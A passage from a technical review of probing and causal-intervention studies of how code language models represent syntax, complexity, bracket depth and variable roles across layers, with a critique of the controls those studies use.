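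| UniXcoder, 12 | 38 | 9 | 52 | 68 |
| CodeGen, 8 | 59 | 5 | 81 | 75 |
| CodeGen, 16 | 61 | 5 | 80 | 80 |

Anand and colleagues report that the number of clusters was significantly higher than the number of labels for all models and tasks, usually about twice as high. They conclude that the encoding is nonlinear and that simple probes are not enough. Their figures don't fully support this. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT need exactly five clusters for the five distances at layer 5, and CodeGen needs five at both layers, which makes these encodings linear by their own test. Wan and colleagues, using a linear map, also found the peak for tree distance at layer 5.

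Extra clusters may also make little difference to a linear probe. With all tokens included, GraphCodeBERT's last layer needed nine clusters for the five distances. But the two clusters for distance 2 held 999 and 48 pairs, so a flat boundary might misplace only a few of them. Troshin and Chirkova repeated their linear-probe tests with a classifier that had hidden layers. The results were much the same, except on data flow, where the stronger classifier did significantly better. Linear probes may therefore underestimate what models encode about data flow, but there is less reason to distrust them on syntax.

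Anand and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy on tree distance that the hidden states do not distinguish types of identifiers or subtle differences in syntax, such as that between `if a:` and `if a == b:`. They argue that without these distinctions, a model can't evaluate the condition and so can't follow the program's flow. They suggest that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers.

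An accuracy of 70%, where chance is 20%, shows that considerable information about such differences is present. The larger claim also fits poorly with what later models can do. Qwen3-4B, a transformer only slightly larger than the tested CodeGen model, solved 40% of Di Cicco's tasks on the first attempt.

Nobody appears to have applied DirectProbe to cyclomatic complexity, and INSPECT used only linear probes. A stronger probe might raise the low scores, but the control labels would be even more necessary than with a linear probe.

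### Controls for a layer profile of complexity

A convincing profile would need the following, with the same functions and labels throughout:

1. A baseline that predicts complexity from token count alone, with a nonlinear classifier as well as a linear one.
2. A control at every layer with labels shuffled among functions of similar length, or classes matched for length. JEMMA's eight million methods should make matching feasible.
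3. The same network with random weights, probed at every layer and with the same choice of summary vector.
4. A baseline that counts branching keywords and symbols, and a second test that such counts can't solve. Three `if` statements in a row and three nested ones have the same keywords and the same cyclomatic complexity, 4. But their Npath complexity is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second. A probe that could tell such pairs apart would have to use how the branches fit together.
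5. A probe with a hidden layer alongside the linear one, both with control labels, to check whether the peak depends on the type of probe.
6. Repeated splits of the data, with the best layer chosen without the test functions. Di Cicco's procedure chose layer 30 in only 16 of 50 splits and layer 29 in 13, so a single split could easily have suggested a definite best layer where there was none.

The first of these would take very little work. INSPECT's datasets are public, and a classifier with a single input trains in seconds.

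## Larger generative models, 2025 and 2026: syntax early and late, code metrics near the output

Most current models that write code are decoder-only, but the layer profiles for length and complexity come almost entirely from encoders and encoder-decoders. Karmakar and Robbes tried two decoders for INSPECT and left them out because the probes scored badly. Work from 2025 and 2026 fills part of this gap, with profiles of node types in two large models, a profile of complexity in a smaller model, and a test of many code metrics at a single layer near the output.

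### Which token to probe in a left-to-right model

In a decoder-only model, only the last token's vector can reflect the entire function, so that token has to serve as the summary. In `f`, it is the closing brace. Training only requires its vector to help predict the text that follows, and the number of branches in `f` may matter little for that. Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on the brace alone, but it mixes in vectors that reflect only the first few tokens of `f`.

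Node types have a related problem, because the parent of each `x` in `f` depends on text that comes after it:

| Text up to `x` | Next in `f` | Parent of `x` | Another possible continuation | Parent of `x` then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for(int x` | `: a)` | enhanced_for_statement | `=0; x<9; x++)` | variable_declarator |
| `if(x` | `>0)` | binary_expression | `++>0)` | update_expression |
| `s+=x` | `;` | assignment_expression | `*2;` | binary_expression |

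A decoder can only guess the continuation, so even a perfect probe on its vector for `x` would make some mistakes.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, measured how much the choice of token matters. They probed five decoder-only models with 2 to 12 billion parameters for variable roles, a set of eleven categories from the psychology of programming. In `f`, for example, `s` is a gatherer, a variable that accumulates the effect of individual values. For one test they used 1,698 pairs of programs, each consisting of an original and an edited copy in which the variable no longer had its role. The probe had to give the original the higher score, so guessing would succeed half the time. These are the results at one layer of each model:

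| Position of the vector | Correct pairs (%), range over the five models |
|---|---|
| The variable itself | 49.5–59.4 |
| The end of the statement | 79.0–91.5 |
| A later mention of the variable, inserted for the test | 85.6–92.0 |

At the `s` in `s+=x`, the model has not yet processed the addition that makes `s` a gatherer. A few tokens later it has, and the score at the same layer rises from near chance to about 80% or more. Vasson and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position, so the low scores don't come from applying a probe at a position it wasn't trained on. A poor choice of token could therefore have caused failures like those in INSPECT.

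A simple classifier that used only short character sequences from the code up to the inserted mention got 75% of the pairs right, so not all of the high scores reflect an understanding of what the variable does.

### A U-shaped profile for node types

The most direct evidence on node types in large decoders comes from Yin, Gu and Shen's *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (December 2025). They probed the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model with 64 layers, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Base versions have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

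The probe is similar to the AST node tagging of 2021. Yin and colleagues parsed the programs in HumanEval-X, a benchmark with solutions to the same problems in several languages, and matched every token to a node type such as `FunctionDef`, `ForStmt` or `BinOp`. They trained a linear probe at each layer on the tokens' hidden states.

The accuracies appear only as curves, which are U-shaped for both models. Accuracy is highest in the earliest layers, falls sharply, reaches its lowest point near layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and recovers toward the output.

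A separate experiment tested whether the vectors depend on the names in the code. Yin and colleagues replaced the variable names in each function with random strings of two to seven characters and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. They averaged the hidden states of each version and computed the cosine similarity between the original and the renamed copy. They did the same for solutions to one problem in different languages. In both comparisons, similarity was at or near its highest in a band of intermediate layers that included the lowest point for node types:

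| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy on node types | near layer 9 (28% of the depth) | near layer 36 (56%) |
| High similarity despite new names or another language | layers 8–15 (25–47%) | layers 31–43 (48–67%) |
| Best layer for detecting clones | 9 (28%) | 38 (59%) |

Yin and colleagues call these bands concept layers. In their account, the lower layers process surface syntax, the concept layers represent what the program does in a form shared across programming languages, and the upper layers restore the grammar needed to write valid code.

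The clone detection results support the middle part of this account. The researchers classified two programs as clones if their averaged vectors were similar enough, without any fine-tuning. The best F1 score was 0.823 for Llama and about 0.86 for Qwen, compared with 0.684 and 0.768 when they asked the same models directly. These results also indicate that the high similarity between renamed copies in the renaming test is meaningful. If a layer produced similar vectors for any two programs, it would be useless for telling clones from other pairs.

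*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also found information about program meaning in the middle layers. Its linear probes predicted tags for the kind of problem a program solves, and they performed best at 50 to 60% of the depth of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. Other probes identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer. So even if the middle layers represent equivalent programs in similar ways, they still encode whether a program is written in Python or Java.

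The claim about syntax in the lower layers is harder to assess. Much of the early peak could come from token identity, which is easiest to recover near the input. Accuracy would then fall as later layers mix in context, even if the model still represented code structure equally well. Yin and colleagues do not describe a control task or a split of the vocabulary between training and test data, either of which would help separate token identity from syntax. A dip of only a few points would also be weak evidence that the middle layers abstract away from syntax.

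Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, used a test in which recognizing the keyword is not enough. For each of 24 Python constructs, one set of prompts contained the construct, and the other contained only its keyword, in a string, a comment or a variable name. Linear probes distinguished the two sets with 97.6 to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one Yin and colleagues studied.

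Scores this close to 100% in every layer can't show much of a dip, and the task is easier than choosing among many node types because a quotation mark can be enough to identify the answer. But the result shows that at least some syntactic distinctions remain easy to recover in the middle of the network.

### Task and model as causes of the U-shape

Probes usually recovered syntax best from the middle layers of the small encoders, but those are the layers where they do worst in these two decoders. The difference is partly due to the tasks. The middle-layer peaks came mostly from probes that rebuild the syntax tree or locate a token in it. On tasks about single tokens, such as INSPECT's keyword tagging, encoders peak early too.

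The early peak can disappear in decoders too when the labels depend more on context. In Ma and colleagues' tagging test, whose labels include a token's parent, scores for StarCoder and CodeLlama improved over the first layers and then leveled off. So the early peak in the newer study is probably due more to the choice of labels than to the type of model.

The recovery toward the output is more likely to come from the model. In a decoder-only model, the upper layers have to turn each token's vector into a prediction of the next token. After `if(x`, that prediction should favor an operator or a closing parenthesis over a semicolon, and a probe could use this information to infer the node type of `x`. BERT and CodeBERT were trained to restore hidden tokens, so they did not have to predict a neighboring token from every visible token's vector. Yin and colleagues similarly attribute the recovery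 to the need to produce valid syntax.

A rise at the last layer can also have a technical cause. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that for some models, standard software returns the last layer's vectors only after a final normalization step, but returns the other layers' vectors without it. A profile that includes both compares two different quantities. This could explain an isolated jump at the last layer, such as the one Ma and colleagues found in StarCoder and CodeLlama, but not a recovery over several layers.

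Models of the same design also differ in where they encode code structure. Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever a construct was present but not when only its keyword appeared. These neurons made up the largest share of active neurons around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Each model used nearly the same layers for Python and Rust. Wilam concludes that the location of code structure depends on the model, so researchers have to find it again for each one.

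The layer where syntax is found also depends on the method. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) places a syntax circuit in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at layer 29, near the opposite end of the same network.

Separating the effect of the task from that of the model would require training the same probes on both kinds of network, with node types and whole trees as targets. The most informative missing experiment would be to run AST-Probe on Qwen2.5-Coder. If whole trees were easiest to recover from that model's middle layers, the dip in node-type recovery there could not mean that those layers had lost the syntax. Yin and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-Coder, a successor to the model they probed, is a mixture-of-experts model.

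### Code metrics in the next-to-last layer

Research on security vulnerabilities provides the evidence on size and complexity. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) asked why language models had stopped improving at finding vulnerable functions. They compared five fine-tuned models with a classifier given only 23 code metrics, such as the number of loops, local variables and syntax-tree nodes. On PrimeVul, a dataset of about 220,000 C and C++ functions, the best language model had an F1 score of 20.7% and the metrics classifier 20.3%. Using only the number of local variables, the metrics classifier still reached over 90% of its full score.

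The researchers then tested whether the language models contained the same information. They took the vector from the next-to-last layer of each fine-tuned model and trained a linear regression to predict the logarithm of each metric:

log(metric) ≈ w · h + b

The logarithm makes errors proportional. Predicting 20 nodes for a tree of 10 counts as much as predicting 200 for a tree of 100. The score is the coefficient of determination,

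R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a regression that does no better than always predicting the average.

Of the five models, UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul are small encoders, while CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 are decoder-only models with about 7 billion parameters. The number of nodes in the syntax tree, a measure of size, was the easiest metric to predict, with an R² of 0.91 for UniXcoder, 0.86 for PDBERT and 0.80 for CodeGen 2.5. The height of the tree, the number of local variables and the number of `if` statements without an `else` were also among the easiest to predict. Weissberg and colleagues say the regressions could predict most of the metrics effectively, but they published the results for cyclomatic complexity only in a chart.

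UniXcoder's R² of 0.91 can be consistent with its scores on the 2021 length task, where fine-tuned versions put only 50 to 56% of methods in the right range, because accuracy counts every wrong range as a full error, while R² depends on the size of the error. If a function has 60 tokens and the probe predicts 45, the prediction falls in the wrong range, but the error hardly lowers R² when function sizes vary widely.

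This method also makes a high score for complexity hard to interpret, because the regression could rely on size, the problem that led Karmakar and Robbes to predict classes instead. A regression on node count alone would show how much of the R² for complexity comes from size. Weissberg and colleagues count conditional statements and the logical operators `&&` and `||`, as their appendix shows, so a function with none of these has a complexity of 0, which has no logarithm. They presumably added a constant before taking logarithms, and the choice of constant affects how much the simplest functions influence the score.

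Fine-tuning may also have made the metrics easier to recover. Size and the number of variables help to predict which PrimeVul functions are vulnerable, so training on that task could lead a model to represent them in its last layers. Fine-tuning UniXcoder for code search, by contrast, made complexity harder to recover. Adding the 23 metrics to the models' vectors changed the F1 score for finding vulnerabilities by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which suggests that the fine-tuned models already represented the metrics' useful information. Only a probe of the same models before fine-tuning could show whether they represented it before then.

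The experiment covers only one layer, so it can't show where in the network code size or complexity is easiest to recover. CodeGen 2.5 could reach an R² of 0.80 near its output whether R² rises, falls or stays flat across the layers. UniXcoder's lead doesn't show that encoders represent code size better, since the models also differ in parameter count and pre-training.

### Choosing where to cut a model

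*LPASS*, by Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (May 2025), reports a layer profile for cyclomatic complexity in a decoder-only model. The researchers wanted to save time and memory by removing a model's upper layers before fine-tuning it to identify types of vulnerability. They used probes to decide how many layers to keep.

The models were the 24-layer version of BERT and a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and 18 layers. The probes predicted two properties of C and C++ functions from three datasets. One was cyclomatic complexity, with the five classes 1 to 5. The other was Halstead difficulty, which depends on the variety of operators and on how often operands recur, with six classes. For each layer k, the researchers computed

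loss(k) = accuracy at the best layer − accuracy at layer k

and cut the model at the layer where the sum of the losses over all datasets and both properties was smallest.

The total loss was smallest at layer 15 for BERT, counting the embedding layer, and at layer 5 for Gemma. The researchers removed 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18. The trend was clearer for complexity than for Halstead difficulty. Gemma's losses changed little after layer 5 or 6, so the cut marks the start of a plateau more than a sharp peak. BERT's cut came fairly late, at over 60% of its depth. This roughly agrees with INSPECT, where BERT's layers ranked higher and higher up to the next-to-last one.

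Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tried to predict a fine-tuned model's precision by adding a constant to the accuracy of its probe. For complexity, the constant was 38 percentage points for BERT and 23 for Gemma, and the average precision was about 84% and 81%, respectively. Subtracting the constant from the precision gives an estimated probe accuracy of roughly 46% for BERT and 58% for Gemma, where chance is 20%. The larger, newer model therefore seems to do better on complexity, but the samples differed because BERT processed functions of up to 512 tokens and Gemma up to 1,024.

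The early plateau in Gemma would be consistent with a rough count of branching keywords, which should take only a few layers of attention to collect. But *LPASS* calls its probes linear while using a multilayer perceptron, which has at least one hidden layer and may do some of the counting itself. That would favor early layers, where the model has done less processing. The paper also doesn't specify which token's vector represents the function.

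The cuts worked well. BERT lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy at identifying vulnerability types on each dataset. The shortened Gemma, 57% smaller than the full model, gained 2 to 3 points on two datasets and lost about 1 on the third. Some of its gain came from the training setup, because limited memory forced the researchers to restrict weight updates more in the full model than in the shortened one. With the same restriction on both, the shortened model's accuracy was 0.8 points lower than the full model's on DiverseVul and 0.5 points higher on Big-Vul.

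This success is weak evidence that complexity is best represented at the chosen layers. When the researchers removed 15 of Gemma's 18 layers, accuracy fell by only 2.5 to 7 points. If three layers are enough to do the task fairly well, many different cuts will work, whatever the probes measured. The small drop also fits the finding of Weissberg and colleagues that simple metrics rival language models at finding vulnerabilities. In the researchers' comparison, removing layers at random reduced Gemma's accuracy by at least 20%. But random removal can take out early layers whose output all the later ones need, so a better comparison would be to cut the top off at every possible layer.

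### Bracket depth and coding agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced function length layer by layer in a large code model. The closest recent work to the complexity probes is *Refit the Probe*, in which Jiang trained probes to predict how many brackets are open at each token of a Python function. In `f`, the count at the `x` in `x>0` is 3 because the method's brace, the loop's brace and the condition's parenthesis are all open.

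Bracket depth suits left-to-right models because it depends only on earlier tokens and is simple to compute, as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In small transformers that Jiang trained on pure bracket sequences, a linear probe recovered the depth almost perfectly from the first layer on. In Mamba, which updates a running memory instead of using attention, the information built up over several layers. The same transformers also built up information gradually when deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. So a late peak for one property doesn't mean that a model represents all structure late.

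The results on real code were less clear. Only 7 of the 16 possible depths occurred in 2,000 pieces of code. Overall accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points from balanced accuracy, which gives every depth equal weight, so a probe could score well on ordinary functions by getting the common shallow depths right. Jiang also had to fine-tune the pre-trained models, Pythia and Mamba, so their profiles don't show what pre-training alone produces.

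Other recent work studies programs that a model is still writing instead of finished functions. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* collects hidden states while an agent works through a programming task and trains linear probes to predict properties of its code at each step. It also tests whether probes trained on one benchmark work on another, which none of the early studies of length and complexity did. But it samples only layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, so it cannot locate a peak to within ten layers.

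## Whether models use the structure that probes find

A probe's accuracy shows what a classifier can recover from a layer, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. Suppose a probe at layer 5 detects that the `x` in `x>0` is part of a comparison. Probe accuracy at each layer would be the same whether later layers use this information to predict the next tokens or make the same predictions from the nearby `if(`.

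Networks store some information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance from a trained network even though the property was random noise in the training data. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change or remove part of a hidden state, run the rest of the network, and compare the new output with the original.

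### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties of English from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could beat a constant guess of the most common label. For a probe with a single weight vector w, one round replaces each hidden state h with

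h − (w·h / w·w) w

With w = (1, 1) and h = (5, 1), subtracting the component of h along w gives (5, 1) − 3 · (1, 1) = (2, −2). After this subtraction, every hidden state gets a score of 0 from that probe, so its scores can't be used to distinguish them.

Deleting directions damages a vector whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted equally many random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before any removal. These are some of the results in percent:

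| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT's word prediction depends on part of speech but not on where phrases start, even though its last layer evidently encodes phrase starts. The researchers conclude that word prediction also depends on syntactic relations, but the evidence is weaker because removing random information did nearly as much harm as removing the relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests two newer methods that aim to remove the target property while deleting less of everything else.

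Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at earlier layers and let the later ones run. Probe accuracy at each layer was a poor guide to where removing part of speech hurt word prediction most. When the word to be predicted was hidden from the input, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could recover part of speech accurately only toward the last layers. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11.

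A small effect is also hard to interpret, because later layers can restore the information that researchers removed. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of a probe on a later layer by only 6 to 13 points.

Node types would suit this test, since CodeBERT's training task of restoring hidden tokens probably depends on them. Cyclomatic complexity is harder to test because it isn't obvious which output should change if a model no longer represents the number of branches in `f`. A test on the next token alone could easily find no effect.

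### The search for a language circuit

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, from October 2026, applies interventions to ten open decoder-only models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-7B, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and two of Qwen2.5-Coder. The study examines "syntax" only in the narrow sense of whether the next token opens a piece of Python or of another language (Rust, C# or PHP). Its results therefore don't directly address node types, but a study of node types would need the same method.

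The main prompts come in 64 pairs, one in Python and one in the other language. Each contains a short example function and ends with a language tag, so that the model must open a new function. The score is

Δ = P(tokens typical of the other language) − P(tokens typical of Python)

If a model assigns a probability of 90% to `fn` and 2% to `def`, Δ for Rust is 0.88. The researchers then look for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for the choice. Each component is an attention head or the feed-forward network of one layer.

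1. On the prompt in the other language, replace each component's output with its average over all prompts, and rank the components by how far Δ falls. Keep the top 12 or the top 40.
2. Copy each kept component's output from that run into the run on the Python prompt, and record how far Δ rises.
3. Combine components, starting with the most effective, until they achieve 90% of the effect of copying all of them.
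4. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.

With 12 components, the search found a circuit that beat the random sets in 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and language. With 40, it found one in 6 of the 15. The choice of 12 or 40 would therefore have changed a researcher's conclusion about how often the preference has a particular location in these models.

These are the six circuits. The last column divides the rise in Δ by the difference in Δ between the two original prompts.

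| Model | Language | Components in the circuit | Rise in Δ | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rust | feed-forward, layer 9 | 0.066 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | C# | 39 of the 40 candidates | 0.612 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | C# | feed-forward, layers 5 and 29 | 0.023 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PHP | feed-forward, layers 25 and 29 | 0.049 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | PHP | feed-forward, layers 22–24; one head in layer 27 | 1.250 | 71% |
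| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | C# | feed-forward, layer 12 | 0.018 | 1% |

Only one of the six circuits, the one for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is both small and has a large effect. Four of the others beat random sets but account for less than 5% of the difference, and the other has 39 components, too many to identify a location. For Rust, the search in the same model returned components in layers 3 and 19, which did no better than random ones.

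The word "probe" in the paper's subtitle refers to the set of prompts, and changing the prompts had an even larger effect. The researchers repeated the search for C# and PHP with 128 pairs of real functions. The difference in Δ between the two prompts fell from about 1.6 to less than 0.012 in all ten combinations, and the search found no circuits. Real functions usually end at a point where no keyword from either list is likely to follow. This result limits the circuits found with the first set of prompts to cases where a model has to open a function right after a language tag, but it doesn't refute them.

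The study also shows how an intervention can mislead. Copying C# outputs into CodeLlama's Python prompt made the model more confident in Python. In this and the other four such results, the search had kept every candidate component, including late ones whose outputs fit only the context they came from. Copying those outputs puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and it then predicts the most likely continuation, which after a Python tag is Python. All five results were statistically significant when compared with random sets, so that comparison did not reveal the problem.

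A claim that a property sits in a given layer therefore needs to specify at least the prompts, the number of components allowed and the output measured. The researchers recommend reporting results for a range of component counts instead of one. Probing studies rarely measure the model's output, so their claims about location are weaker still. For example, the dip in the middle of the U-shaped profile in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* doesn't show that the middle layers don't use node types.

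### When an answer becomes usable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, a study first posted in June, compared what a probe can recover at each layer with what the model itself can do with the same vector. They used short Python programs whose result is a single digit. Each prompt consists of a program and a comment that breaks off just before the digit:

```
# The value of result is "
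```

A linear probe at each layer predicts the digit from the last token's hidden state. For the second measure, context-stripped decoding, the researchers ran the model on the comment alone. At one layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the full prompt, then ran the remaining layers. The comment alone makes some digits more likely than others, so they subtracted the scores from an unmodified run on the comment. If the correct digit then has the highest score, the remaining layers can decode the answer from that hidden state without access to the program.

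In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe was first correct an average of 10.7 layers (38% of the network's depth) before both methods were correct at the same layer. Across 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. On programs where the model had to work out which branch would run, the probe was first correct at 17% of the depth on average, and both methods were first correct at the same layer at 50%.

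The definition may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The gap ends only when both methods are correct, so it can't be negative, even though the probe was first correct as early as the decoding, or earlier, in only 74% of programs. A lucky early guess by the probe also counts as the start, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row. They also moved vectors into a different, neutral prompt and let the model generate any token. Something does seem to change at the end of the gap, since the correct answer came out in 20 to 44% of cases there, depending on the task, compared with 3 to 18% just before.

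Context-stripped decoding measures when a single vector is enough to produce the answer. It removes the information from the program's other tokens, which later layers can combine with a partial answer in a normal run. The model may therefore still use the answer in the layers within the gap.

In one comparison that directly concerns program structure, the researchers wrote the same computation as a loop and as repeated statements. The probe recovered the answer at similar depths in both versions, but the version without a loop less often reached the point where both methods were correct, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got fewer of those programs right. A layer profile from probes alone would not have shown this difference.

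For programs with two interacting variables, the researchers traced the difference to the feed-forward networks in layers 25 and 26. Copying these networks' outputs from the matching loop version closed 83% of the gap in the correct answer's score, while copying an output from a random other run closed 30%. The matched copies still corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers.

### Parentheses, lists and variable roles

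A model can also contain the right answer in a usable form and still give a wrong one. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, had seven decoder-only models close the parentheses in lines such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three. They converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward neuron directly into scores for the next token, to see which token each one favored. A single head in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7B was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. Most components were reliable for only one number of parentheses and added noise for the others.

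The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. This is stronger evidence of use than any probe's accuracy, because the output changed in the predicted way. The most general heads were usually in the deeper layers, whereas Jiang's probes recovered bracket depth from the first layer of small transformers. The models differ, but Chen and colleagues found the same order, in which information can be recovered from early layers and affects the output in later ones.

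*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments that edited the hidden states of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to change the code structure they represent. Edits meant to have the same effect as moving a letter from one list to another in a Python program changed the output as predicted with 95% accuracy, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. This suggests that the model uses the structure. But the edits changed every affected token at every affected layer, so the result doesn't locate the structure in any one layer.

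The evidence for variable roles is less encouraging. Probes recovered the roles well, with an average AUC of about 0.91 in each of five models. Vasson and colleagues then tried to change the roles in the code that three Gemma models wrote for simple programming problems. They mostly used directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into many separate features, so the experiment only partly tested the directions their probes had found.

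Deleting the direction for a variable's role often removed that role from the code. This happened in 131 of 187 cases for the largest model, but the code passed its tests in only 15 of those 131. When only changes with passing tests are counted, neither deleting nor adding directions worked clearly better than doing the same with random directions. The role may have disappeared mainly because the intervention damaged the model's ability to program. In the smallest model, adding a direction for steppers (variables that run through a predictable sequence) raised the share of programs that call `range` by 20 percentage points. The direction apparently affected syntax that often accompanies the role more than the role itself.

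### Writing out the tree on request

Another approach is to ask a model for the structure directly. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) had models write out syntax trees in an XML format called srcML, call graphs (which function calls which) and data flow graphs (how data moves between statements). The scores below are for Java, and a perfect score is 1. Trees are scored by how similar the model's text is to the correct XML, and graphs by how much they overlap with the correct ones.

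| Task | GPT-4o mini | with one example | Gemini | with one example | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Call graph | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Data flow | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.54 |

Su and McMillan conclude that the models are poor at static analysis (examining code without running it) and don't reason as human programmers do. Fine-tuning the open models on these tasks also did not make them better at writing, translating or summarizing code.

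The tree scores mostly reflect how well a model knows the srcML format. One worked example nearly doubled GPT-4o mini's score, and a single example can't teach a model Java's grammar but can show it which tags srcML uses. Text similarity also gives credit for copying names from the source. Format is less likely to explain the call-graph scores, since an example didn't improve them. CodeLlama's 0.91 shows that the task can be learned, but as with a powerful probe, the training may have taught the skill rather than revealed one the model already had. The study used simple prompts and no reasoning models, so its scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

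A model may use a syntax tree when it writes code even if it can't write the tree out. If a probe recovered the tree from such a model, one could conclude only that the information doesn't reach the output in that form. Most people speak grammatically without being able to draw a parse tree. Writing a perfect tree on request also doesn't show that a model computes one while completing a line of code.

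Nobody seems to have shown such a gap within a single model yet. Probes have recovered full trees only from small models that developers don't use to answer requests, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini have no public weights to probe. With CodeLlama, researchers could run AST-Probe on the hidden states, prompt the model for the trees of the same functions, and then remove the syntactic subspace to see whether the code it writes still parses.
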